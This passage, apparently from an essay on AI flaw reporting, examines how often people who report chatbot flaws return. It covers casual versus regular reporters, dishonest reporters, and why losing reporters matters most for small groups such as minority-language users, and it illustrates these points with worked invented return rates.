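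The best reply is that the few who return may contribute most of the work. Rahman and colleagues' survey of reviewers cites a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors but only 1.7% of commits, or recorded code changes. Suppose that 900 of a company's 1,000 new reporters each month report only once, while the other 100 become regulars, 80% of whom return from one month to the next. Once the numbers settle, the company has 900 one-time reporters and 500 regulars each month. If it annoys the regulars until only 50% return, their number eventually falls to 200, and the total number of active reporters falls from 1,400 to 1,100. Yet the share of new reporters who return the following month falls only from 8% to 5%, so the company could easily conclude that almost nobody returns anyway.

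Code contributions are an imperfect guide to flaw reports, because regular contributors write more code almost by definition, while someone who reports only once may describe a failure that nobody else has seen. With one-time reporters, a company should focus less on keeping them than on making the first report easy to send and asking for missing details before they lose interest. It can't tell in advance who will report only once, so it has reason to treat all first reports with care.

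### Adversaries

Some people who send reports are dishonest and may invent flaws for money or organise supporters to flag content they dislike. A company is better off without them, so a low return rate could be a sign that its defences are working.

Lam and colleagues' regression offers some support for this view. Reverts for vandalism multiplied the rate of leaving by 1.63, compared with 1.39 for other reverts. Rejection was therefore associated with a larger increase in departures among apparent vandals than among people who seemed to mean well, although many vandals would probably have left anyway. But people who seemed to mean well also left at a much higher rate after being reverted, so a company can't assume that everyone it drives away deserved it. It can answer the objection by excluding proven fraud and spam from its return rate.

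Dishonest people also make it harder to measure how many volunteers each group loses. Lam and colleagues were surprised to find that other editors reverted 3.3% of women's first seven edits as vandalism, against 2.1% of men's. They suggest that some troublemakers may have lied about their gender to provoke a reaction. A company that asked reporters to state their background could be misled in the same way. It might do better to group reporters by the language they write in or the product they report on, which are harder to fake and more closely related to the flaws a person encounters.

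### Replacing lost reporters from a vast user base

The most serious difference is the number of users. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, and one in every 1,000 belongs to a certain group. If one in 10,000 of those 800,000 people sends a first report each month, the company gains 80 new reporters from the group every month. Even if it treated them so badly that none of them ever reported again, it would probably hear about the group's common problems soon enough.

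Replacing reporters who leave works much less well for smaller groups. At the same reporting rate, a group of 8,000 people produces fewer than one new reporter a month. The company would average four active reporters from that group with a return rate of 0.8, and fewer than two with a rate of 0.5. Losing one person could remove a large part of what the company hears from the group. The argument for keeping reporters is therefore strongest for the smallest groups, such as speakers of a minority language who use the chatbot for one specialised job.

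Skill also limits how easily a company can replace the reporters it loses. Akgul and colleagues cite research showing that only a small fraction of bug hunters find many bugs, so a newcomer may be a poor substitute for an experienced reporter. A large user base also sends more reports of every kind, which makes any single one easier to overlook, and in the case of Twitter's cropping tool, having someone take the first complaint seriously mattered more than having another user.

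### What a company would have to count

All the monthly return rates here are invented. Real ones would have to come from the AI companies' own records. A useful figure would be the share of each month's valid reporters who report again within a set period, broken down by language, product and the company's decision, because an overall average could hide a shrinking minority, as in the example.

Even a company with complete records would have trouble detecting small changes in the return rate. If the minority's rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the change would be obvious, because about 125 of its 250 active reporters would come back the next month instead of 200. To detect a fall to 0.75 reliably, the company would need about 1,100 monthly records from before the change and as many from after it, or roughly four to six months of each. For a group with ten active reporters, it would need about nine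 years of each, but it could write to anyone who stopped reporting and ask why.
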